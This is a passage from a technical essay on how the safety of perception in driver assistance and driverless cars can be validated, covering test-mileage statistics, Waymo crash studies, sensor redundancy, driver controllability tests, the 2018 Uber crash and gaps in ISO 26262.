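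Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked how much confidence a successful test justifies. If an observer knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for a time *t* without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time *s* is

*t / (t + s)*

When *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another thousand without one, but the test provides very little evidence about the next million. Other evidence, such as a good record of similar programs or a proof, can justify more confidence. But after a test of realistic length, an observer could be confident of a rate of one failure in a billion hours only if they had been almost certain of it before the test began.

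The safety requirement for road traffic is lower than for aviation. One fatal accident in 210 million km corresponds to about one in 4 million hours at 50 km/h. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated the American figures in *Driving to Safety* (2016) from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 miles per hour around the clock, all year.

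| Claim about the death rate, at 95 percent confidence | Distance | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than that of human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| An estimate accurate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 400 years |
| 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 500 years |

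Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving before release and need other methods, along with rules that change as experience grows. Winner and colleagues likewise suggested introducing functions gradually, with each supplying test cases and recordings for the next. They also proposed running new driving software in customers' cars without connecting it to the brakes or steering. The software computes what it would have done while the human drives, so it can be tested over many kilometres without endangering anyone. When its output differs from the driver's actions, developers still have to work out what would have happened if the software had been in control.

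### A new count for each software version

The bound of 3/*n* holds for one unchanged system, but developers rarely leave software unchanged. Suppose Kalra and Paddock's fleet, which covers 22 million miles a year, receives a new version every three months. Each version then drives about 5.5 million miles. If nobody is injured in those miles, the bound for that version is one injury in 1.8 million miles, however many years the fleet has been on the road.

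Testing itself causes many of these changes. If a car brakes for a shadow after 200 million km of a test that allows no errors, the test has failed. The developers will correct the error, but the corrected software has not driven any of those kilometres. It could be worse than the old version, because retraining can also change a detector's output elsewhere. The old kilometres therefore count only if the developers can show that the new detector behaves the same in every other situation.

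Weitzel applies the same principle to tests of whether drivers can cope with a wrong intervention, saying that testers have to repeat them after a change unless they can show that the old and new systems are comparable. Replaying old recordings can reveal new errors, but finding none proves little, partly because the developers have probably used many of the recordings to correct earlier versions.

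### Why harder conditions do not shorten the test

Manufacturers don't drive a car for fifteen years to find out whether its electronics will last that long. They heat the parts. For many kinds of ageing, the rate rises with temperature according to a known law, and the acceleration from a lower temperature *T₁* to a higher one *T₂* is

*exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]*

Here *E* is the activation energy of the ageing process and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. With a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages about 78 times faster at 125 °C than at 55 °C, so 1,000 hours in an oven are equivalent to almost nine years of continuous use. For mechanical parts, engineers increase the load or skip the sections of the test cycle that cause little wear.

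Weitzel and colleagues looked for an equivalent for driver assistance and found none. Someone would first have to define what "load" means for a system that interprets its surroundings. They suggest overcrowded or ambiguous scenes, but there is no law for converting errors in such scenes into errors in normal traffic. A detector that fails often in a crowded market square may do very well on a country road or fail there for a different reason.

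Testers could instead combine the worst conditions in a single test, such as dusk, heavy rain, a dirty lens and a pedestrian in dark clothes. This will probably produce errors quickly, but the combination is so rare that the manufacturer can learn little about the total risk from its error rate. The errors can also arise anywhere between measurement and decision, not necessarily in one weak component that engineers could test on its own.

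A more promising approach is to weight the results by situation, as with the day and night scenes of a data set:

*total error rate = Σ (share of driving in situation s) × (error rate in situation s)*

It is difficult to estimate how much driving takes place under a combination of conditions. If 10 percent of driving takes place on wet roads and 2 percent with a low sun ahead, multiplying the two gives 0.2 percent for both together. The true figure may be higher because the sun often comes out after a shower, and the combination matters because glare from a wet road can blind a camera. Weitzel and colleagues warn that such conditions depend on one another, and they knew of no way to judge whether a list of conditions is complete. They also describe what developers called "pathological cases", combinations that occur far more often than the separate figures suggest or that do far more damage.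 Developers must know these cases in advance to include them, and are unlikely to discover them on a test drive that is barely long enough to cover the common situations.

### What a simulation has to prove

A computer can simulate a billion kilometres without endangering anyone and repeat them for every new version of the software. Developers already used simulation widely. In a *software-in-the-loop* test, the driving software drives a simulated car in simulated traffic. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the real control unit replaces part of the simulation. Regulators had accepted simulation in one case. Under UN Regulation 13-H, a manufacturer that has tested stability control on a real car can use simulation to show that the system works in other variants of the same model. Engineers know the equations for a skidding car well and can check them against measurements on a track.

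For perception, the simulation must also reproduce the sensor's mistakes. If a real radar mistakes a drain cover for a car, the simulated radar has to do so too, otherwise the simulated car will pass a test that the real one would fail. Weitzel and colleagues add that developers have to find the smallest sufficient set of test cases and show that the simulation remains valid across the many conditions that can vary. They also say that the other road users in the simulation need a kind of artificial intelligence, because the outcome often depends on how they react. According to Winner and colleagues, it was still an open question in 2015 how to validate such models and how realistic they had to be for an approval.

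Simulating more kilometres reduces the random error in the result, but the result will still be wrong if the simulated rain is too easy for the camera. To check a simulated rate of one wrongful intervention in 75 million km against reality, developers would need the test drive that the simulation was supposed to replace. They can check smaller parts of the simulation, for instance by filming a street in the rain, simulating the same street and comparing the detector's errors. Simulation can then estimate the error rates in the sum above, but the shares still have to come from real traffic.

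Interest in simulation has grown since, largely because tests on real roads take so much time and money. Fischer (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, called the shift to simulation "inevitable" for this reason. The expense and delay of road tests are good reasons to want valid simulations, but they aren't evidence that any particular simulation is valid.

### What driverless fleets have shown

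By 2025 some companies had driven far enough without a human driver to report rates of accidents causing injury. Fischer describes commercial services as progressing in the United States and China, citing Waymo and Baidu, and work in Europe as still mostly testing. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has published the most detailed comparisons.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, analysed 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They took human accident rates from police records in the same areas and adjusted them for the streets where Waymo's cars drove. Crashes with at least a suspected serious injury were 85 percent less frequent than among human drivers (95 percent confidence interval: 39 to 99 percent). Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96 percent less frequent (87 to 99 percent).

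The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were so few of them. If driverless cars had 2 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 13, the reduction is 85 percent, but with numbers this small the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 98 percent. Even 44 percent would be a considerable improvement.

A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) used liability claims instead of police records, because claims depend less on whether somebody called the police and partly reflect who was at fault. Waymo's cars led to 9 property damage claims and 2 injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with the 78 and 26 expected at human drivers' rates. To answer the objection that the average human drives an older car with fewer safety systems, the study also compared Waymo's cars with only newer human-driven cars,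 and the reductions were almost as large.

Other objections are harder to answer. Waymo's staff took part in both studies. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but human drivers often don't report theirs, so researchers must estimate how many human crashes are missing from the records. For minor injuries, the result depends partly on this estimate. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The cars also operated only in selected cities, with laser scanners, detailed maps and staff who could advise them remotely, so the results cannot be applied to a private car that relies on cameras and drives anywhere.

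Many versions of the software also contributed to this distance. The total is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but the latest version has driven only a small part of the distance. An average can also hide a specific weakness. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children, an error that had hardly affected its injury statistics.

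Deaths are still too rare to show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. At Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause between one and two deaths on average over that distance, with a one in four chance of causing none. If Waymo's record contained one death, its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.04 and 3.7 per 100 million miles, a range that extends far below and well above the human rate. Even over 250 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers could have a 7 percent chance of causing no deaths.

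With so few events, the counting rules matter a great deal. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. This death counts in a comparison of all fatal crashes involving a driverless car, but not in one that considers fault. At these distances, a single death can change the estimated rate from zero to roughly the human level.

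## Relying on the driver, narrow functions and a second sensor

Nobody could show that the trained classifier was safe, so car makers that sold cars with pedestrian braking limited the harm a wrong classification could cause. The car braked as late as possible, and at higher speeds it could only make a collision less severe. Both radar and camera had to detect the pedestrian before the car braked, and the driver could overrule it. These measures suited an emergency brake, but several depend on a person already driving.

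### Braking late, gently or briefly

According to Volvo Cars' information for V40 owners, the car applies the brakes lightly between the warning and automatic braking to prepare them. In its S60 instructions, Volvo Cars explains that the system acts as late as possible to avoid unnecessary intervention.

Waiting gives the tracker more frames, and the pedestrian appears larger in each one. Many apparent conflicts also disappear because the driver brakes or steers. How long a car can wait depends on its speed. To stop just in time from a speed *v* with deceleration *a*, it must start braking when the time to collision is

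*v / (2a)*

A car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking at least 0.35 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle at 20 km/h, and 1.74 seconds before at 100 km/h. Swerving two metres sideways with an acceleration of 7 m/s² takes about 0.76 seconds at any speed. Up to about 44 km/h, the car can therefore still stop in time if it waits to brake until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. If it waits that long at 100 km/h, it will hit the obstacle at 75 km/h.

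The aims that Volvo Cars announced in December 2008 fit this calculation. The system was meant to avoid collisions with pedestrians at speeds below 20 km/h, and collisions with other vehicles if the difference in speed was less than 25 km/h. At higher speeds it was meant only to reduce the force of the impact.

If engineers cannot rule out wrong interventions or prove that drivers can cope with them, they can limit the strength or duration of the braking, as Weitzel and colleagues explain. Suppose the driver behind copies the braking after a reaction time *t*. The gap between the cars then shrinks by

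*speed lost × t*

If a car brakes by mistake at 4 m/s² for one second, it slows by 4 m/s, and the gap to a following driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds shrinks by 6 metres. If the car instead brakes from 130 km/h to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 54 metres. A driver following 20 metres behind can cope with the first error but not with the second. However, limiting the braking in this way also makes it less effective when it is needed. A car travelling at 50 km/h would still hit an obstacle at 36 km/h, with about half its original energy.

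Engineers can program such a limit close to the brake control unit, where it also catches most errors made earlier in the processing chain. It works even if no one knows why the classifier was wrong.

In 2010, Fach and colleagues published counts from the Mercedes endurance test showing that the last stages rarely activated. First-stage automatic braking activated once per 50,000 to 100,000 km, several hundred times less often than distance warnings. The active lane-keeping assistant, which intervenes in the driving, activated every 125 to 150 km. Weitzel and colleagues add that the data came from about 300,000 recordings, with about a fifth of the distance driven in the United States. The counts do not separate justified from unjustified activations, so they are evidence that automatic braking was rare, but not that it was justified.

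### When radar and camera must agree

Volvo Cars raised automatic braking from half to full power with the new system, and attributed the increase to improved sensors. The car braked only if both radar and camera confirmed the object, so a misleading radar echo from a drain cover was not enough to trigger the brake.

As with errors in successive frames, the benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both fail for the same reason. Suppose each sensor misses one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million times. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, the probability becomes

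*0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001*

This is one object in 10,000, a hundred times as many. The result also depends on how the car combines the two sensors' reports. The table also assumes that each sensor reports a false object in one scene in 1,000, and that a tenth of these errors have a common cause.

| Rule for braking | Missed objects | Scenes with a false object |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 1 in 10,000 | 19 in 10,000 |
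| Both sensors must agree | 19 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Volvo's rule, in the second row, nearly doubles the misses but produces far fewer false alarms, which is a good exchange if an attentive driver can deal with the misses. A car without a driver needs few of both. It could use three sensors and follow the majority, which would reduce independent misses and independent false alarms to about three in a million each. But a cause that affects all three sensors would still produce one error in 10,000.

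Engineers can reduce common causes by choosing sensors with different weaknesses. An ordinary camera works poorly at night, while heat from a sunlit road can disturb an infrared camera by day, as Weitzel and colleagues point out. Other causes are harder to avoid. Spray can weaken the signals of cameras, laser scanners and radars at the same time, and two classifiers may both fail on a posture missing from their training data.

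Mobileye, a supplier of cameras and software for driver assistance, wanted to use redundancy to shorten the test drive as well. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, proposed validating separate sensing systems individually and combining the results. Two systems that each fail once in 30,000 hours would fail in the same hour only once in 900 million hours if their failures were independent. If they share a tenth of their failures, they fail together about once in 300,000 hours. The proposal requires only approximate independence, but developers must measure how often the systems fail together to confirm even that. Butler and Finelli had met the same obstacle with independently written aircraft software.

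Redundancy is easier to justify for simpler sensors. Weitzel and colleagues describe three separate sensors that measure the position of an accelerator pedal. The pedal has only one correct position, so a sensor that disagrees with the other two is probably faulty. They find this reasoning insufficient for a system that interprets traffic, because interpretation is uncertain even when every sensor works. If the camera indicates a pedestrian with 60 percent probability and the radar indicates open road, a formula can combine the two, but someone still has to decide whether the car should brake.

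They also describe simpler plausibility checks, in which software can reject a signal that changes too fast, compare two sensors, or calculate a value from other measurements. A stability control system can estimate how fast the car is turning from its sideways acceleration and the difference between the wheel speeds. An equivalent check on a tracker could reject a pedestrian who appears to move three metres between two frames, which at 25 frames a second would mean running at 75 m/s. Such checks remove impossible objects, but a motionless, person-shaped shadow on the road passes all of them.

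### Testing whether drivers can cope

The driver was the last safeguard. According to Volvo Cars' owner's manual *Volvo S80*, the driver's actions always have priority, and the system does not intervene while the driver is actively steering, braking or pressing the accelerator, even if a collision is imminent. A driver can therefore stop unnecessary braking by pressing the accelerator. But a driver who keeps a foot on the accelerator because they have not seen a pedestrian may also keep the system from intervening.

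Manufacturers had to show that drivers could handle wrong interventions, and the industry wrote a common guide for doing so. ACEA, the European car makers' association, released it as the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), for systems that sense the surroundings and actively help with steering, braking or accelerating. The guide came out of three European research projects called RESPONSE, which ran from 1998 to 2008, according to a successor, EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022). It covers defects, behaviour at the limits of a system and foreseeable misuse, so it includes errors of perception that ISO 26262 left out. It is based on the principle that the driver always remains responsible.

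ACEA gives three ways to reach the final proof of controllability: a panel of experts from different fields, a test with ordinary drivers who do not know what will happen, or a direct recommendation by the development team. The test with drivers is the most objective. A trial succeeds if the driver avoids a collision.

For class C2, in which at least 90 percent of drivers must be able to avoid harm, the Code asked for at least 20 valid trials, Weitzel and colleagues report. If only 85 percent of all drivers could cope, the probability that 20 randomly chosen drivers would all succeed is

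*0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04*

At the usual 95 percent confidence, twenty successes therefore support a claim of about 85 percent, which is below the 90 percent required for C2. Showing 90 percent takes 29 drivers, all of whom must succeed, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For C1, which requires 99 percent, the number rises to 299. The table gives the probability of passing each test, depending on the true proportion of drivers who can cope.

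| Drivers who can cope | 20 out of 20 | 29 out of 29 | 299 out of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 12% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 95% | 36% | 23% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 75% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 74% |

A system that exactly 90 percent of drivers can handle, which is the limit, fails the 29-driver test about 19 times out of 20. Even one that 99 percent of drivers can handle fails it a quarter of the time. A manufacturer can instead plan for 46 drivers and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence and lets the 99 percent system pass 92 percent of the time. But each test covers only one situation, and a team that wants results for wet roads, bends and heavy traffic has to recruit new drivers for each. This makes the expert panel attractive, especially for C1, although its judgment is harder for an outsider to check.

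The tests also have to frighten drivers without endangering them. In a driving simulator, testers can let a situation end in a crash and don't need a finished car, but they must show that people react there as they do on the road. Weitzel and colleagues describe another method, in which the driver of a real car on a closed site sees virtual traffic through a display. In a third, the car is driven in real traffic while the tester sits in the passenger seat with a second set of pedals. Each method is more realistic than the one before, but testers can safely stage a narrower range of dangers.

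The activation counts suggest that a driver covering 14,300 km a year would experience first-stage automatic braking about once every three and a half to seven years. Drivers get no practice with such a rare event, so a useful test must surprise them. Participants who expect something to happen will probably react faster than drivers on an ordinary trip.

### When the driver becomes a monitor

An automatic emergency braking system intervenes while the driver is driving, whereas in partly automated driving the machine drives and the driver has to notice its mistakes. Volvo Cars had already warned owners that relying entirely on its braking system would considerably increase the chance of an eventual accident.

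When a driver supervises the system, an accident requires a system error that the driver fails to correct. Suppose the system makes a dangerous error every 100 km and the driver overlooks one in 1,000, which gives one uncorrected error every 100,000 km. Developers then improve the system until it errs only every 10,000 km. If the driver has seen nothing go wrong for months and now overlooks one error in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors is unchanged. These numbers are invented, but they show why better perception doesn't automatically make supervised driving safer. Some conditions, such as darkness or low sun, can also cause both the driver and the camera to fail.

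On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system, detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), so she was roughly 110 metres away.

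The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber's developers had not designed it to account for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it repeatedly treated her as stationary. It detected that she was in the car's way only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

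Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid reacting to false alarms, during which the system was to check the danger or the operator was to take over. When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision, so it only sounded a warning and began to slow down gently. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked immediately at its permitted maximum of 7 m/s², it could have slowed to about 15 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

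The operator had been watching a programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely reviewed the camera recordings of the remaining one.

Uber's delay, like Volvo's late braking, was meant to avoid false alarms and relied on a person to deal with the misses. A person can do that while driving, but nobody was driving in Tempe. Uber had also switched off the car's Volvo emergency brake while its own system was driving, partly to prevent interference between the two systems' radars. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the crash for the investigation. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A manufacturer's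 simulation of its own system is limited evidence, but it suggests that a narrow system can still be valuable when the driver isn't watching. It also shows how much the technology had improved, since Volvo had switched off pedestrian detection in the dark in the earlier S60.

### Findings on supervised cars in 2025 and 2026

In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of Autopilot, a driver assistance system that Tesla's customers must supervise as they drive. In 59 of 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the impact, long enough for an attentive driver to react. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether this was enough.

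In January 2025 NHTSA extended its investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Cars using it had hit stationary vehicles in two fatal crashes at night in 2024. NHTSA reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or more, to avoid false detections at long range. Spanfelner and colleagues had described the same compromise for a radar brake in 2012. Like earlier manufacturers, Ford relied on the driver to see stationary vehicles, but drivers using BlueCruise no longer had to steer.

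In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas with the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. It set out to examine, among other things, whether drivers had any warning or enough time to intervene. A controllability test would have to establish this for every manoeuvre the system can attempt in a city.

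In March 2026 NHTSA moved a separate investigation, into poor visibility, to a more detailed stage covering about 3.2 million Teslas. Drivers can compensate for an impaired camera only if they know it is impaired, but in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system had not recognised that glare or dust was impairing its cameras, or had alerted the driver only immediately before the crash.

These investigations are most useful as evidence about the kind of failure, since in each case the driver reacted too late or had little chance to react. They do not establish a crash rate, because NHTSA collected reports of failures but not the distance driven without one. The open cases may end without a recall.

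Testing organisations have begun to assess the driver and the system together. Tough describes a grading scheme by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, that balances a car's competence against how well it keeps the driver engaged. A more capable car can lose points if it encourages the driver to stop paying attention. The scheme's first version covered only motorway-like roads, although drivers can use some of the systems elsewhere.

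### A simple checker around a complex component

Without a driver, a manufacturer can no longer use controllability to lower a risk rating. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) suggests assuming the worst controllability class, C3, for a fully automated car. According to *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025), even makers of components that contribute nothing to the automation therefore face stricter requirements when those components go into automated vehicles, although the components work and fail exactly as before.

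Koopman and Wagner propose replacing the driver's supervision with a second piece of software. A complex component, which may be a learned one, plans what the car should do. A simpler monitor checks each plan against written safety rules and shuts the function down if the plan breaks them. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high ASIL with conventional methods, while the complex component needs only a lower one. A rule for the monitor might be that the car must always be able to stop within the free distance *d* ahead:

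*vt + v² / (2a) < d*

At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 19 metres to stop. Programmers can write this check in a few lines and prove that the code is correct without understanding how the complex component chose its speed.

The weak point is *d*, the length of free road. If the monitor takes *d* from the component it is supposed to check, its calculation will also omit any pedestrian the classifier has missed, and it will approve the plan. The monitor therefore needs its own perception, and engineers have to show that this perception is safe.

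The monitor's task may be easier, however, because it can stop for a solid object without identifying it as a pedestrian or a lamp post. A laser scanner and a few geometric rules might be enough for that. This would have helped in Tempe, where the software kept reclassifying the object but had detected something in the road for several seconds. Yet steam and plastic bags also reflect laser light, and a monitor that stops for them will brake needlessly. If engineers make it less sensitive, it will miss more real obstacles. The monitor also has to predict whether someone standing on the kerb will step into the road, and for that it must distinguish a child from a lamp post.

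Shutting down is also harder without a driver. An automatic emergency braking system can switch itself off and leave the car as safe as one without it, but a driverless car on a motorway has to keep steering until it has stopped somewhere safe. Koopman and Wagner suggest a simpler backup system that only has to work for the short time this takes. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact, for which its rule was to pull over. As it did so, it dragged the pedestrian, who was still under the car, about six metres.

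## Why no common method formed

Around 2012, engineers could assess perception by rating hazards, scoring a detector on labelled pictures, counting brake activations over millions of kilometres and testing how drivers coped with a wrong intervention. But each method gave its result in a different unit, such as an ASIL, misses per labelled pedestrian or activations per kilometre. Engineers had no accepted way to combine these results into a judgement that the perception was safe enough to sell. This was partly due to the missing specification, and partly to how the standards came about, how the industry divided its work and what the law required.

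### A standard for malfunctions

When ISO 26262 appeared in November 2011, Volvo was already selling a car that braked for pedestrians. The standard's drafters had adapted it from IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics in all industries, and concentrated on malfunctions. *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems* (Martin, Tschabuschnig and colleagues, 2017) quotes the limit stated in ISO 26262, which "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems), even if separate performance standards exist for them.

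Weitzel and colleagues list ten standards for driver assistance functions such as adaptive cruise control and lane departure warning. These standards were not meant to prove functional safety, so neither they nor the functional safety standards covered a detector that mistook a shadow for a pedestrian.

The numerical targets left the same gap, because ISO 26262 required engineers to calculate failure rates only for random hardware faults. They had to estimate how often a camera's memory chip would fail, but not how often its classifier would misread a street. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that IEC 61508, by contrast, applies the idea of residual risk well beyond hardware. For instance, it uses the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would far outweigh the benefit.

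Van Eikema Hommes examined the 2009 draft of the standard for the US government in the summer of 2011, before the final version appeared. In *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, Van Eikema Hommes (2012) criticised the draft's focus on failures, pointing out that a system can be unsafe even when none of its components has failed, and that the draft gave engineers no way to identify software design errors that could cause a hazard. The second edition did not follow until 2018. Carmakers replace a model about every five to seven years, so they could develop and sell a whole generation of cars under the first edition.

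### Suppliers, carmakers and vision researchers

A carmaker often bought the sensor and its detection software from a supplier and decided for itself how the car should react. The same camera could trigger a warning sound in one model and full braking in another. One false pedestrian detection every 1,000 km would be a nuisance in the first car and a serious danger in the second. Judging the consequences of errors therefore required both the error rates, which the supplier could measure, and the carmaker's knowledge of the car.

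The two sides had no agreed form for exchanging this information and did not even agree on the grades that ISO 26262 defined. Van Eikema Hommes found that carmakers rated the same supplier's component differently, which affected legal liability and development costs. The review suggested that the government might help standardise the ratings, but warned that engineers can assess a component's safety only within a specific system.

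A common test suite would have let carmakers compare detectors from different suppliers. Spanfelner and colleagues, four of whom worked for the supplier Bosch, explained that such a suite was not feasible. The tests would have to suit the type of sensor, because a radar and a camera make different mistakes. But the sensor techniques were new and far from standardised, and firms treated essential details as intellectual property. Carmakers also wanted their products to differ. According to Martin and colleagues, each developed its assistance functions alone and sold them under its own trade names, with slightly different behaviour.

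Vision researchers had common tests in data sets such as Caltech and KITTI, but they had designed them to compare algorithms, not to supply the error rates that safety engineers needed. Some researchers tried to bridge the gap. Enzweiler and Gavrila, for example, estimated how many false alarms a driver would tolerate in ten hours. Safety engineers seem to have drawn little on this work. The seven references in the paper by Spanfelner and colleagues are three standards documents, a court judgment, a paper on writing requirements, a textbook on functional safety and Bosch's own paper on acceptable risk, with none about computer vision. A single reference list is slight evidence, but it fits the later Swedish survey, in which no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning.

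### What the law required

German law required cars to be approved before they could go on the road. The licensing regulations included a general requirement that vehicles be safe and specific rules for parts such as brakes and steering. According to Weitzel and colleagues, the regulations referred to technical standards only in exceptional cases, such as warning markings, so approval did not directly depend on ISO 26262.

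Standards mattered mainly because of product liability. After an accident, a manufacturer had to be able to show that its design had met the state of science and technology when the car went on sale, and published standards helped define the minimum. No such standard covered errors of perception, so a manufacturer could not be sure what evidence a court would accept.

Regulators could be much more specific when they made a system compulsory. EU Regulation 347/2012, which covers the emergency brakes required in new lorries from 2013, prescribes the warnings, the latest they may begin, and the speeds at which the brake must work. It also suggests methods for analysing faults and sets out tests. These fixed tests cannot show how often a brake will activate without cause in years of ordinary traffic.

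Experience with cars already sold put little pressure on the industry to agree on a method. Weitzel and colleagues knew of hardly any prominent cases of inadequate functional safety and considered two explanations. The first was that existing controls may have worked, because manufacturers feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Audi and Toyota had both suffered badly from suspicions that their cars accelerated unintentionally. The second was that failures may have occurred without anyone being able to recognise them.

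The second explanation is plausible for perception. If a car brakes for a shadow, the driver may think the car detected something they had overlooked. An engineer who later reads the stored data may find a pedestrian in it, because the data record what the system perceived. A manufacturer could look for indirect signs of such errors, such as a brake that activates unusually often on one trip, or a collision that the system classified as unavoidable but never happened. Weitzel and colleagues did not know whether any manufacturer counted such cases. They found no evidence that the existing controls were failing for driver assistance, but could not tell whether these controls would be enough for more complex systems.

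### The four options in 2012

Spanfelner and colleagues described four ways in which the industry could respond.

The first option was to ignore functional insufficiencies, which they considered the worst choice because a misread scene can be as dangerous as a broken part. The second was for each firm to develop its own solution. This might be unavoidable for an entirely new technology, but in the long term it would leave firms without a common basis for comparing products or defending themselves in court. In practice, Volvo's and Mercedes's approaches were closest to this option. Each firm had its own combination of endurance tests and limits on when and how hard the car could brake.

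The third option was to borrow a standard from another field, but Spanfelner and colleagues knew of none that would give a satisfactory result. They preferred the fourth, which was to apply ISO 26262 where a specification existed and extend it with methods from other standards for the rest.

### Why other industries had no ready answer

Rail and aviation had certified safety-critical electronics for much longer. The table summarizes a comparison that Weitzel and colleagues adapted from Ständer.

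| | Aviation | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's training in theory | Over 750 hours | About 800 hours | Over 21 hours |
| Operator's practical training | Over 1,500 hours | About 400 hours | Over 9 hours |
| Training on the vehicle type | Required | Required | Not required |
| Outside control of movements | Air traffic control | Signallers and control centres | None |
| Accident investigation | Independent state body, for every accident or serious incident | Independent state body, for every accident or serious incident | Certified experts, in individual cases |
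| Time between models | About 20 years | About 20 years | 5 to 7 years |

Rail and aviation mostly avoid the need to recognise unknown objects. A train usually cannot stop within the distance its driver can see, so signallers keep the track clear and the driver obeys signals. Driverless trains run on a closed track, and their platforms either have doors at the edge or are monitored continuously by cameras and other sensors. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft several kilometres apart, and an onboard system warns the pilot 15 to 35 seconds before a possible collision. Car drivers often have only one or two seconds to react, and may meet a child or a flock of sheep that no control centre knows about.

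Aviation's software methods also depended on written requirements. Under DO-178B, its software standard, developers checked whether their tests covered the requirements, but a pedestrian detector's most important requirement had no testable form. Aviation did have experience with neural networks. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes flights in the early 2000s in which NASA used one to help control a modified F-15 fighter, partly so that the pilot could still steer normally if the aircraft lost some control surfaces. But a human pilot was on board, the flights took place over a sparsely populated desert, and the network did not have to recognise obstacles.

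The car industry could more easily have copied the institutions of rail and aviation. German rail had a guideline that explained how to apply its safety standards and obtain approval, and European aviation authorities referred directly to DO-178. Manufacturers in both industries could use other methods if they could justify them. Weitzel and colleagues found no equivalent for cars, though the industry's Code of Practice on controllability came closest. Martin and colleagues add that aviation had a committee to harmonise its standards, and that the car industry had begun to see the need for one.

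Factories offered a closer technical parallel. IEC 61496-4-2 covers cameras that protect people from machinery. Spanfelner and colleagues describe it as an approach to recognising people in a production environment, but write that car makers could not apply it directly. They give no detailed reasons. One likely reason is that a factory can control the lighting, the camera's position and who enters the area. A factory machine can also usually stop safely when it is unclear whether someone is there, while a car that stops without reason on a motorway may cause a crash.

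IEC 61508 offered little help with learned components. It grades safety functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4 (strictest). *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, says the 2010 edition advises against artificial intelligence above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The author found no mention of artificial intelligence in ISO 26262 and concluded that, in theory, the IEC 61508 advice would also apply to cars. Yet the car industry appeared to be using the technology widely.

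*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) overstates this advice when it describes artificial intelligence as "previously forbidden" in an industry covered by IEC 61508, because "not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Analog Devices also quotes a more favourable clause about using artificial intelligence to support supervision in systems with several differently designed channels, which is a different task from detecting pedestrians. Neither passage explains how to show that a trained detector is safe enough.

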